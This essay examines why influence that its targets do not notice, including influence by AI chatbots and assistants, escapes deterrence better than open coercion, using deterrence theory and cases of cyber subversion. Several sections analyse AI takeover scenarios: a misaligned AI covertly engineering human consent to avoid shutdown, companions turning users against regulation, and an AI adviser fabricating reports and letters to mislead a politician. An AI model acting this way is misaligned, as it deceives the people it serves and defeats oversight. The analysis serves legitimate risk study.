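# Why influence that its targets do not notice is harder to detect and deter than coercion

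## How coercion, manipulation and deterrence work

Coercion and manipulation are both ways of getting people to do what someone else wants, but they leave their targets in very different positions. Suppose an official tells a state employee that she will lose her job if she votes for the opposition. She knows that someone is trying to influence her, roughly who it is, what he wants and what may happen if she refuses. She may well give in, but she may also vote as she likes in secret, tell a journalist or complain to an election monitor.

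Now suppose nobody threatens her, and she instead asks a chatbot about the two candidates. Every sentence in its answer is true, but the answer describes one candidate's scandals at length and covers the other's in half a line. The company that runs the chatbot may have intended this slant, or the slant may have come from training without anyone choosing it. If the answer changes her vote, she will remember making up her own mind and will see no reason to complain.

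Societies restrain open threats partly by deterrence. People who might make threats expect to be punished for them, or expect them to fail, and both expectations usually depend on somebody noticing the threat. Whether influence through AI systems escapes this deterrence depends first on what "manipulation" means, because people use the word for several different things, and only some of them are hard to notice.

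### Coercion, persuasion and manipulation

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening harm. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes it from brute force. Someone using brute force takes what they want directly, and force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion works only if the victim decides to comply, so the victim has to expect the harm, know what the coercer wants, and believe that complying will avert the harm. A driver who hogs the road is threatening a collision, and other drivers give way because they care about their cars and limbs. Schelling remarks that the same threat does nothing against an unmanned vehicle.

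Persuasion, in the narrow sense used here, means giving people reasons they can examine and weigh. A canvasser who tells a voter that one candidate's transport plan would shorten her commute is persuading her, because she can look up the plan.

Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* starts from the common idea that it is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. Its example is Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and is unwilling to use force. He could still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, do her a small favour first so that she feels obliged, make her doubt her own judgement, or let her know that he will sulk. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common. Some think that manipulation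 bypasses reason, which fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it but hardly fits Tonya, who is thinking the whole time. Others treat it as trickery that plants a false belief or a misplaced emotion, which describes what Iago does to Othello but doesn't fit peer pressure well. Others treat it as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor.

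For questions about deterrence, manipulation can be defined broadly as influence that works by something other than giving the target reasons to weigh. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz's distinction that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation interferes with the way she chooses among them. The official took away the option of voting for the opposition and keeping the job, whereas the chatbot did not change any of the voter's options.

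### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

On one influential view, manipulation is hidden by definition. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert in this sense when the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. By this definition, a target who sees through the attempt has not been manipulated.

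This view is reasonable, because someone who knows that another person is steering her can discount what she hears and go on deciding for herself, which she can't do if she doesn't know. If the view were correct, every successful manipulation would go unnoticed while it worked, and much of the question about deterrence would be settled by definition.

But some manipulation seems to be obvious to everybody, including its target. Klenk (2021) collects several cases in *(Online) manipulation*. In one, which comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He is obviously trying to make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. In another, Zaire, an online marketing specialist with no plans for children, sees more and more advertisements for baby products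 as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits from it, and she does her best to ignore it, but she still starts to wonder about having children.

Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that Janice was either unable to resist her father, in which case he coerced her, or able to resist and didn't, in which case she acted on a bad reason. Either way, he did not manipulate her. Klenk takes this dilemma seriously and grants that hiddenness offers a tidy way to separate manipulation from coercion, but finds it odd that the nature of an act should depend on the target's alertness or on luck. Suppose a car salesman works on a buyer's pride by asking what the buyer's colleagues would think of the car. On the hidden-influence view, he manipulates the buyer if the buyer is too tired to see through the pitch, but not if the buyer sees through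 it, although he does the same thing both times. The view also raises a practical worry, because if awareness makes manipulation vanish, the easy policy is to educate the public and leave the manipulators alone.

Someone who defines manipulation as hidden influence could instead define it as *attempted* hidden influence. That definition covers the salesman's case but not Janice's, because her father did not try to hide anything.

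Klenk's own proposal is that manipulators choose whatever method works, without caring whether it shows the target any reasons for doing what they want. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, renames this trait "indifference", because the earlier term, "carelessness", suggested laziness and manipulators are often painstaking, and applies it to software. YouTube's "watch next" feature selects videos that keep people watching, regardless of whether the videos give them any reason to watch. By this test, a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes also counts as manipulative, which some readers will think is too broad. Klenk concedes that the test risks including too many generative AI systems.

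The attraction of such a test is that it needs no villain. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), also by Klenk, gives the example of automated A/B testing, in which software shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and keeps whichever produces more sales. A designer who wanted only a "good" page can end up with one that exploits its visitors. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, see the same possibility in AI systems trained on human feedback such as clicks or watch time. A recommender might learn to draw people into a long video series because those who have already sunk hours into one tend to carry on. This complicates deterrence in a way that has nothing to do with hiding, since the prospect of punishment cannot put anyone off a plan that nobody has. (It can still give a company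 a reason to check what its system has learned.)

Carroll and colleagues also treat covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. This fits the cases better than a yes-or-no test. Zaire knows everything about the advertisements except perhaps how well they are working. A user of the slanted chatbot may know that chatbots can be biased without realising that this particular answer was biased.

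Manipulation is therefore not always hidden, so this report uses a separate term, "unnoticed influence", for influence whose target does not recognise that anyone is trying to influence her. Klenk credits a weaker claim to the philosopher Marcia Baron, that manipulation typically works best when hidden and that manipulators hide it if they can. This weaker claim is enough to support the worry about deterrence.

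### Punishment and denial

Deterrence means discouraging an act by changing what the actor expects to result from it. The theory developed around nuclear weapons but applies more generally. *Reimagining Deterrence* (De Spiegeleire, Holynska and colleagues, 2018) quotes the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who described deterrence as the negative side of political power, the power to dissuade. Snyder wrote that deterrence "does not have to depend on military force", because one party can threaten some other sanction if the other performs a forbidden act, or promise a reward if it does not.

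Snyder's lasting contribution was to distinguish deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, traces the distinction to a 1959 paper about how to keep the Soviet Union from invading Western Europe. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that the attack will fail, as a strong army on the border might. Deterrence by punishment convinces the attacker that retaliation will follow, whether or not the attack succeeds. Punishment threatens much greater damage, but the attacker may doubt that it will ever come, because a defender who fears further retaliation has reason to hesitate. Denial threatens less damage, but the threat is more certain and easier for the attacker to estimate. Snyder thought that no absolutely sharp line could be drawn between the two (an army that holds a border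 also kills some of the attackers).

In Schaub (2009), a would-be attacker compares the expected value of attacking with the expected value of holding back, and deterrence works if the threat makes attacking worth less than holding back. Denial reduces the benefits the attacker expects from attacking, and punishment increases the harm the attacker expects to suffer for it.

A threat also cannot work unless the target hears and understands it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling recalls the trouble that British and American diplomats had in the early 1950s with Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister, who may not have understood their warnings. Conveying the penalty is not enough. "One more step and I shoot" gives the target a choice only if he also believes that he will be safe if he stops.

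Coercion and unnoticed influence differ most in whether the target has to know about the attempt. A coercer has to tell the victim about the threat and what it is for, and the victim may be able to show that message to other people. A manipulator has no such message to deliver and often has good reason to keep the attempt secret. Zaire's advertisers can tolerate her knowing what they are doing, but a company that tilts its chatbot's political answers probably needs to hide it, because a voter who found out could allow for the tilt or ask her questions elsewhere.

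Like a coercer, a defender must make its threat known. Deterrence works by influencing the other side's intentions, so an election authority that keeps quiet about a good method for catching slanted chatbots will catch some of them but deter nobody. If it does not know whom to warn, it can still publish a rule with a penalty, much as criminal law does. Schelling makes this point about prison, whose success as a threat is measured by how few people go there and depends on people understanding the consequences.

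Influence that begins unnoticed is also hard to deter because the defender discovers it, if at all, after it has started. Schelling distinguishes deterrence from what he calls compellence, which means making an opponent do something, or stop. A defender trying to deter an opponent can set a line and wait. Getting someone to stop what he is already doing is harder, because the defender has to move first and say how much stopping would be enough. Subversive activity is one of Schelling's examples, and he observes that even a demand to end it altogether is ambiguous, because the activity is "complex, ill defined, and hard to observe or attribute". A defender who wants to end influence that began unnoticed therefore has a compellence problem, and may be unable to tell whether the other side has complied.

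### Hiding the activity and hiding the sponsor

An attempt at influence can be hard to detect or hard to attribute. Detection means establishing that the attempt took place, and attribution means establishing who was responsible. Someone who wants to avoid punishment can try to prevent either.

If the voter receives an anonymous threatening letter, she knows that someone is trying to coerce her but not who. Influence operations are organised efforts, usually by a state or a hired firm, to shift opinion or decisions in some population. Many of them also hide only who is behind them. A foreign state that runs a few hundred fake accounts wants people to read the posts but hides its own part in them. An operation with a hidden sponsor is covert, even if its posts are public. With the slanted chatbot, by contrast, users can see the company's name at the top of the screen but not the slant. If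 a foreign intelligence service had secretly paid someone inside the company to introduce the slant, both the slant and its sponsor would be hidden.

Sponsors can benefit from concealing their role even when the concealment is incomplete. Schelling imagines a driver who pushes another car out of his way by nudging its fenders. If he can make it look accidental, or blame an impetuous chauffeur, he doesn't lose face even if the attempt fails. Some philosophers think this kind of hiding is what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Gregory Whitfield, who argues that manipulators use methods that make their intentions obscure and deniable, even when the influence is in full view. A company can easily deny that it intended an AI model's slanted answer, because it can blame the training data, and that explanation may be true.

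### What a target who notices can do

The voter who receives the official's threat has three things open to her. Each supports deterrence by a different route.

A voter threatened by an official can resist in a secret ballot by promising him her vote and then casting it for the opposition. If enough voters do this, the threat gains him nothing, and an official who foresees this has less reason to make it. This is deterrence by denial, and it works even if nobody knows who made the threat. A chatbot user who recognised a slant in an answer could also resist, by discounting the answer or looking elsewhere.

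A target who notices an attempt to influence her can report it. Her report lets an election monitor, a newspaper or a court investigate an otherwise private experience, and it usually contains clues about the source. This raises the chances of detection and attribution, which punishment depends on. Reporting also helps a little with deterrence by denial, which means making attempts less likely to succeed, because a warning prepares the next target.

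A voter who knows she was coerced can demand a response. Officials who know about an abuse may prefer to ignore it, since acting takes effort and may provoke the other side. An angry voter with a lawyer, or thousands of angry voters, make it harder for officials to do nothing. This pressure supports punishment at the last step, when the evidence has been gathered and someone has to decide whether to use it.

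None of the three is available to someone who has noticed nothing. Other people can take over some of the work. Researchers can put the same question to a chatbot many times and compare the answers, and a company's employee can talk. But the victim of a threat supplies the first alarm free of charge, and where influence goes unnoticed somebody has to go looking for it. (How often people do notice AI influence is a matter for experiment.)

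### The basic condition

The reasoning about punishment fits in one line. The prospect of punishment deters an actor when

*chance of detection × chance of attribution × chance of a response × cost of the response > gain*

The chance of attribution is conditional on detection, and the chance of a response is conditional on attribution. The left side is the penalty the actor should expect. All the quantities are the actor's own estimates, because he acts on those.

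To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose that an open threat and hidden influence each bring a gain of 10, and that a response to either brings a loss of 100, in any unit.

| | Detection | Attribution | Response | Expected cost | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open coercion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 64.8 | above about 15 |
| Hidden influence | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.25 | above about 444 |

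The expected loss from the open threat is more than six times the gain. Hidden influence offers the same gain and carries the same penalty, but its expected loss is far smaller than the gain. To deter it by severity alone, the defender would have to threaten a penalty of more than 444, and would then face the problem Snyder identified with punishment, which is that the other side doubts very large threats.

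Because the chances multiply, one low chance can keep the expected penalty below the gain even when the others improve. With these numbers, perfect attribution would raise the expected penalty for hidden influence only to 4.5, and a guaranteed response would raise it only to 7.5, both less than the gain. Raising the chance of detection above two thirds would be enough by itself. This ranking depends on the inputs, though, and someone who thinks that detection is already good but that governments don't act on it would use different numbers and get a different ranking.

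The condition assumes that the actor keeps the gain even if punishment follows. Yamashita gives an older formula, from the political scientist Alexander George, which counts the benefit only if there is no retaliation: *p(C + R) > (1 − p)B*. Here *p* is the probability of retaliation, *C* and *R* are the attacker's costs and expected damage, and *B* is the benefit. This suits an invasion, because retaliation may undo the conquest, but retaliation cannot undo a vote that has already been cast. The choice of formula makes little difference when retaliation is unlikely. The penalty needed under George's formula is always smaller by exactly *B*, so here it is about 434 instead of 444.

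Denial changes the other side of the inequality by reducing the gain. If influence has no effect on a target who notices it, a 0.15 chance of noticing lowers the expected gain from 10 to 8.5, still far above the expected punishment of 2.25. But noticing also makes punishment possible, so a higher chance of noticing both lowers the expected gain and raises the expected punishment. If attribution and response remain as poor as before, the two effects together deter the influence once the chance of noticing exceeds 0.4, whereas punishment alone would require a chance above two thirds.

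The condition also covers only cases with one possible culprit. When there are several suspects, a defender may punish the wrong one, and an actor who expects to be blamed whether or not it acts has less reason to hold back.

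## The view that unnoticed influence escapes deterrence

An actor who expects to go unnoticed has little punishment to fear. Some writers on AI risk go further and argue that actors will choose influence over force because influence provokes no response. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous writer KAP on the AI forum LessWrong, gives the fullest version of this argument. KAP imagines an AI system with its own aims, running in a few large data centres that people could switch off. If the system tried to take control of weapons or infrastructure, somebody would probably notice and shut it down. KAP asks why it would not "engineer" human consent instead.

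Applied to any actor, the argument runs as follows:

1. The actor wants something that other people would prevent if they understood the plan.
2. If the actor tries to take it openly, those people will notice and respond with shutdown, retaliation or punishment.
3. If the actor instead influences people until they accept the result, nobody responds.
4. Influence can deliver enough of what the actor wants, or can weaken resistance until an open attempt is safe.
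5. So an actor whom others could stop has reason to prefer influence.

The argument depends on deterrence working well against open force. If nobody punished coercion, an actor would have no reason to go to the trouble of winning people over. Better deterrence of coercion could therefore push some actors towards influence instead of making them give up.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which KAP defends by saying that "Humans are attuned to overt threats, and are less attuned to memetic threats", meaning threats that spread as ideas. KAP presents the whole scenario as very uncertain and doesn't claim that it is the most likely one.

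It also assumes a lot. The system has to understand human psychology in detail, plan far ahead and talk to very large numbers of people, while still being unable to seize infrastructure safely. AI progress has to stay in that range for a long time, and no rival system can be close behind. KAP scored some of these conditions from 0 to 10, where 10 favours the threat most, and gave 3 for planning, 3 for influence and 2 for the absence of rivals. (The scores date from late 2025. AI systems handle much longer tasks now, but several companies still have models of similar strength.)

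*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another LessWrong essay, assumes a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in general, that is only slightly more persuasive than the best human politicians. It responds to a friend of the author who held that "the world is reactive", meaning that people adapt to new tricks and push back. The essay argues that Lenin and Bonaparte took over states anyway, and that an AI could back several ambitious people at once and drop the ones who got nowhere. But Lenin and Bonaparte took power in public, with soldiers, and everybody noticed. Their careers support step 4, that influence can achieve a great deal, but give little support to step 3.

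*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) assumes the least about AI. The tools are programs that find, test or write whatever will move a chosen audience. People operate them, so the AI needs neither human-level general intelligence nor aims of its own. Kokotajlo expected both the tools and the defences against them to improve, the tools only slowly, and predicted "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". The essay does not itself make the argument about deterrence, but it adds the worry that a society whose members reason worse will also be slower to notice its problems, including the decline in its own reasoning.

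### Why nobody might respond

People who have come to want an outcome have no grievance about it. The voter with the slanted chatbot might learn of the slant years later and still say she picked the right candidate. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI researcher Beth Barnes imagines companies using their companion chatbots to fight unwelcome regulation. Users sincerely oppose the law because they feel sorry for a companion that "is afraid of getting modified or shut down". KAP predicts something similar on a larger scale, where a following becomes a legitimate human interest and attacking it becomes politically damaging.

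This reason holds even if nothing is hidden. Everybody could see the movement, and some might know that an AI system had started it. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Katja Grace argues that an AI system too weak to take over the world might do better by shifting people's values a little, for instance by writing, making videos or taking its values for granted in conversation with billions of people. Grace agrees with KAP that influence may be the better option, but adds that systems doing this would be "much more visible" than systems that hide their aims and wait. If so, society would at least get a warning.

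Small shifts may also never cross the threshold at which anyone reacts. Governments and newspapers mostly react to events, such as a leaked memo or a stolen election, and a gradual change may not produce one. KAP's system only ever has to take the next step that wins some support at little risk. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that chatbots move opinion on AI regulation by half a percentage point a month. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so one month's change would be lost in the noise. Six points over a year would probably show up, but the polls couldn't tell anyone whether the cause was a chatbot, a recession or a good speech. Gradual influence hides its cause better than it hides the change. (Going slowly also has a price, as scholars of subversion point out.)

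A third reason is that private conversations leave no shared public record. If a party runs a dishonest television advertisement, its opponents can see it and complain. A commentary from Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) describes a chatbot's pitch as invisible by comparison. The chatbot can draw on hundreds of earlier chats about a user's health, money and relationships, and it can change its pitch with every reply. Two users might get opposite messages and never find out. Companies often keep logs of these conversations, but then the evidence belongs to a company that may itself be the suspect.

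### Influence over the responders

If the influence also reaches the officials, executives or journalists who would have to respond, the chance of a response falls as the influence succeeds, so it is a mistake to treat that chance as fixed in the condition for deterrence. Open coercion tends to make a response more likely as it spreads, since more victims usually mean more complaints.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay, describes how an AI might influence a busy politician without her noticing. Her AI adviser tells her that a longtime aide is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff has noticed that the aide is often absent. The AI fabricates a think tank report, with convincing graphs, that criticizes the aide's advice on foreign policy. She also receives letters from constituents, some of them fabricated by the AI, demanding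 action on an issue the aide told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for evidence on the aide's side, it gives her the weakest it can find. She also remembers that she once overruled the AI on an infrastructure bill, and that her state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs.

Nobody has pressured her. She believes the AI because it has usually been right, and because checking every claim would make her slower than rivals who don't. According to the essay, she was "never even going to try" to spot the lie.

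One objection is that governments adopt new technology slowly. In response, the essay cites a January 2026 announcement by the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the AI model Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. This shows that officials are exposed to AI, but not that they would believe it if it told them something false. Another objection is that people are stubborn. The essay has a better reply to this one, which is that the reasons for trusting a reliable adviser don't depend on any particular claim, so they apply to the false ones too. Still, the politician has worked with her aide for years and has evidence about him that never passed through the AI.

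Someone else might also catch the lie and tell her. The essay argues that this probably wouldn't help much, because the AI controls what information reaches her and people often keep false beliefs after hearing the truth. Its example is the tobacco executives who kept saying that smoking was safe. This is a poor example, because the executives had a financial motive to say so whatever they believed. A competing AI could also expose the lie, if the two systems don't collude and someone has set up the second to check the first.

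The essay deliberately assumes a pessimistic case, in which AI outperforms people at every remote job, pursues hidden aims and faces no safeguards. But responders can be influenced under much milder conditions. For example, an election official who reads only AI summaries of her mail may never see the complaints about the AI, even if nobody planned it.

### Reflexive control

Soviet theorists studied a related idea called "reflexive control." Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, traces it to the 1960s and to V. A. Lefebvre, who defined it as a process by which one enemy passes to another the reasons or bases for making decisions. In later definitions, the controller feeds an opponent specially prepared information so that the opponent voluntarily and independently makes the decision the controller wants.

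The controller starts by studying what the theorists call the opponent's "filter", the set of concepts, knowledge and experience that a commander uses to separate true reports from false ones and useful reports from useless ones. The controller then finds the filter's weakest point and sends information through it. The side that better imitates the other's reasoning has the advantage. If side A ignores how side B thinks, A's "degree of reflex" is zero. If A models B as someone who takes no account of A, it is one. If B models A in that way and A allows for it, it is two.

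During the Cold War, the Soviet Union paraded fake intercontinental missiles with enormous warheads. Its planners knew that foreign attachés reported what they saw at the parades, and they prepared further false evidence for the intelligence services that would follow up. They hoped that Western scientists would waste years trying to copy technology that didn't exist.

Thomas's other main example comes from Moscow in October 1993, when opponents of President Yeltsin were occupying the parliament building. The security services let demonstrators overrun a police communications post, then broadcast a staged conversation between two senior officers about storming the building. One of them said to "get the Chechen", meaning the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi came out on the balcony and urged the crowd to seize a television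 station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to move against them. Thomas got the story from an interior ministry lieutenant, so it may be embellished.

Khasbulatov and Rutskoi noticed a threat but didn't realize that somebody had staged it for them to see. Unlike KAP's converts, they had good reason to feel aggrieved afterwards. Reflexive control works before the victim realizes what has happened. That may be enough in a war or a coup, where the victim often can't undo the decision, but it doesn't produce lasting consent.

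Russian theorists have not treated it as a safe replacement for coercion either. Major General M. D. Ionov's list of methods includes ultimatums, threats of sanctions and shows of force. He also warned that the enemy may discover the attempt and take countermeasures, and that better reconnaissance makes exposure more likely.

The theory still has followers. *Applying Principles of Reflexive Control in Information and Cyber Operations* describes it as deeply rooted in Russian ideas about information warfare. AI could make it easier to learn the opponent's filter, which is the hardest part of the theory to apply. A chatbot's logs contain much of what a Soviet planner would have wanted to know about a person, and an assistant that picks and summarises an official's reading is already part of her filter.

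### States, companies and AI systems

KAP wrote about an AI system with its own aims, but a state, or a company that steers its own product, could use AI in the same way. The steps of the argument do not hold equally well for all three.

| Step | State using AI | Company steering its product | AI system with its own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Others would prevent it | Often | Sometimes | By assumption |
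| 2. An open attempt brings a heavy response | Abroad more than at home | Weak | Strong, if people are willing to shut it down |
| 3. Accepted influence brings none | Doubtful | Strongest here | Depends on the developer |
| 4. Influence achieves enough | Plausible for limited aims | Plausible for limited aims | Unproven |

A state that openly attacks a strong rival risks sanctions or war. At home, a dictatorship may have little to fear from open coercion, and so less need for subtler influence. Barnes mentions two chatbots in China, XiaoBing and BabyQ, that went offline in 2017 and were changed to stop making negative remarks about the Communist Party. Abroad, a state usually has to work through models and platforms that other people own, and any of those owners might notice. But its aims can be modest, and misleading one ministry for a month may be enough.

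A company can seek influence openly by lobbying or advertising, which may draw criticism but is unlikely to lead to a shutdown, so fear of a response gives it little reason to hide its influence. But it has the best chance of going unnoticed, because it controls both the product and the logs. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, described the danger in 2014 in The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*. On the day of the 2010 American midterm elections, Facebook had shown users reminders to vote. According to Quartz's *Five subtle ways Facebook could influence the US presidential election this fall*, the reminders went to 60 million people and led 340,000 more of them to vote, or about one in 176. Zittrain pointed out that Facebook could send reminders only to people who favoured one side. Every reminder would be truthful, and no user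 could tell from her own screen that her neighbour hadn't received one.

Quartz took the practice to be entirely legal. If so, discovery would bring embarrassment but no legal penalty, and step 1 holds only where embarrassment is enough to stop a company. But a company needs employees to carry out such a plan, and any of them could reveal it. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* describes AI companies turning to advertising and racing to collect data on what people do online, which gives them a commercial reason to steer users even if they have no political ambitions.

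The threat of shutdown makes step 2 seem strong for an AI system with its own aims. But KAP also rated shutting down or severely curtailing AI in its current form 8 out of 10 for how unthinkable it already is. If that is right, the system has less to fear than the argument implies, although an attempt to seize weapons would presumably change people's minds. KAP credits another LessWrong writer, Vladimir Nesov, with a further difficulty: patient persuasion makes sense only for a system that has time for it, and if faster routes to power exist and many developers can build systems capable of taking them, at least one of those systems will probably try.

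The three can also combine. Commenters on KAP's essay observed that a company could instruct a capable model to win the public over, without any AI needing aims of its own.

### Millions of people or a few

Any of the millions of people a plan has to move could discover it. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of noticing and reporting the influence, the chance that at least one does is *1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*. With ten million people and a one-in-a-million chance each, the chance that nobody reports anything is about 1 in 22,000. This is a serious problem for the view but not a fatal one, because the expected number of reports is only about ten, and ten people who say that a chatbot is biased are easy to ignore.

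Holders of this view reply that influencing a few key people may be enough at first. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes the head of an AI company as the obvious first target. Such a person probably expects AI to turn out well and feels some attachment to a system they helped to create. Winning them over would also let the AI reach many others through the code that the company's models write and their chats with almost a billion people. If five targets each have a 1 per cent chance of noticing and reporting the influence, the chance of discovery is only about 5 per cent.

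KAP considered this plan and rejected it. Winning over a small circle of insiders might split the company unless they were all persuaded at nearly the same time, and alarmed legislators, voters or foreign governments could still force a shutdown. KAP's system therefore tries to win a mass following. The two essays answer the objection in incompatible ways, because a broad campaign exposes itself to millions of people, while a narrow one leaves most of the people who could respond uninfluenced. A plan might begin narrowly and widen later, but it would then have to survive both dangers.

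### What evidence could test

Part of this view is speculation about systems that may never exist, but it also rests on three premises about people and institutions that researchers can check now.

The first is that people do not notice the influence. An experiment with shoppers bears on this. If most people notice the influence and discount it, step 3 fails for ordinary users, although a trusted adviser might still influence a politician undetected.

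The premise that hidden influence is strong enough to matter is more doubtful. Barnes points out that evolution should have left people fairly hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers they have no reason to trust, and that political campaigns mostly have small effects. But people may spend months with an AI companion or assistant, and Barnes compares its possible influence to that of a charismatic and opinionated spouse. Even so, Barnes guessed in 2021 that persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as more standard failures to align AI. Researchers have since tested a chatbot that covertly argued with its users for weeks. Such experiments measure average shifts, and a small average shift could still decide a close election. They provide much less evidence about whether an AI could get a chosen executive to make a particular decision.

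The view also depends on outsiders failing to notice what the targets missed. Investigators have exposed enough influence operations to show what gave them away and how long detection took, but the record excludes those that nobody has found.

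## The view that hidden influence limits itself

On this view, unnoticed influence usually goes unpunished but may not be worth much, because staying hidden takes time, keeps operations small and forces the manipulator to work through people and systems that somebody else controls. In the invented example above, hidden influence brought a gain of 10 and an expected penalty of 2.25. If hiding cut the gain to 2, the same penalty would exceed the gain and be enough to deter the manipulator, even without better detection.

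Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) develops this argument for subversion, by which he means secretly exploiting weaknesses in a system of rules and practices to turn the system against an adversary. A spy might take a job at a factory and damage the machinery in a way that looks like an accident. A hacker does much the same to a computer network. Both hide the activity as well as its sponsor, and both cost little compared with an army because the victim's own equipment does the damage. But the equipment still belongs to the victim. Soldiers on a secret mission can keep fighting after they are discovered, but a factory owner who discovers the spy can have him arrested, and a company that discovers a virus can delete it and close the security hole it came through.

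### Speed, intensity and control

Subversion is slow because subverters have to learn how a system designed by other people works and find a weakness in it before they can exploit it. Spies have had to learn new languages. Hackers may study a system for months, and if their code fails, they can't use blackmail or physical force on the program instead. The Stuxnet virus, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took five years to develop.

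Stronger effects make discovery more likely. Maschmeyer measures intensity by how badly an operation hurts each target and how many targets it reaches. Hurting a target badly usually requires deep access to something guarded, and reaching many targets gives more people a chance to notice. Stuxnet, for example, spread far beyond the enrichment plant at Natanz, apparently by accident, and an antivirus firm in Belarus found it in 2010.

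The subverter also has limited control, because somebody or something else carries out the operation. Spies crack under pressure or change sides. The Morris Worm of 1988, a program meant only to map the early internet, disrupted much of it. A system the subverter only partly understands may also react in ways nobody planned.

Maschmeyer calls this a trilemma because improving one of the three tends to worsen the other two. Hurrying leaves less time for reconnaissance, which leads to mistakes. Going after bigger targets without getting caught takes longer. Keeping tight control takes preparation and usually means fewer targets. A patient operation could in theory be both powerful and precise, but it would be too slow to use in a crisis, and the longer it takes, the more chances there are for someone to find it.

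### Five operations in Ukraine

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five cyber operations against Ukraine. Investigators attribute four to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, and the same service was probably behind the fifth. He chose Ukraine because conditions there favoured the attacker. Russian and Ukrainian are closely related languages, Russia had spies inside Ukrainian institutions, and it had years to practise.

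| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers down for up to about 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before election day |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without electricity for up to six hours | Staff switched to manual control |
| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | A 75-minute outage around midnight | The hackers entered the wrong network addresses |
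| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 Ukrainian computers disabled | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets hit | The hackers restrained its spread |

Only NotPetya, which Sandworm hid in an update to a popular accounting program, had a measurable strategic effect. It cut Ukraine's GDP for the year by about 0.5 per cent, but Ukraine kept its pro-European course. The malware also spread beyond the hackers' control, hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft, and led the United States to impose sanctions and later indict six Russian officers. The hackers reused most of the code for BadRabbit, but they made the damage reversible and required victims to click on a fake software update, and its effect was too small to matter.

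None of the five operations was fast, powerful and well controlled at once. This is decent support for the theory, since such an operation would have counted against it, but five operations, mostly by one group, are a small sample. They were also acts of sabotage, which victims notice when the damage occurs, if not before, whereas influence can succeed without its targets ever noticing.

In the 2015 case, all the affected power companies had discovered the intruders months earlier, but none reported the intrusion or acted on it. This is awkward for the theory. Maschmeyer attributes the hackers' success in getting that far to luck, but the companies' inaction suggests that discovery limits an operation only when someone responds.

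### Healey's objections

Jason Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, accepted that there are trade-offs between speed, intensity and control but denied that they have much to do with subversion, because American bomber commanders planning daytime raids on Germany also faced them. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that a bomb is just as destructive if the victim knows it is coming, while a hack usually stops working once the victim finds it. He applied the trilemma to anything that relies on "secret manipulation", which would include hidden persuasion.

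Healey also wanted to treat secrecy as a fourth quantity that attackers trade against the other three. Chinese hackers who broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange servers hardly tried to hide, and gained speed and reach. Maschmeyer answered that all subversion requires some secrecy. The hackers had started small and expanded only after a security firm exposed them, and Microsoft soon closed the holes. Healey's version is more useful for questions about deterrence, because how hard an actor tries to hide depends on what it expects to happen if it is discovered, and an actor that fears no punishment can be careless.

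Healey and Maschmeyer also disagreed about scale. Russian hackers got access to 18,000 organisations by compromising a single supplier, SolarWinds. Healey thought such one-to-many attacks could achieve far more than the one-to-one attacks researchers usually study. Maschmeyer replied that attackers have less control as scale grows, and that mayhem rarely serves a strategic goal.

Healey also complains that judging each operation separately can miss the combined effect of many small ones. This complaint matters more for influence, and Maschmeyer's reply does not address it. The AI system in KAP's scenario takes only small steps, so a test that looks for a measurable shift in the balance of power would rate each one as negligible.

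### From hacking to persuasion

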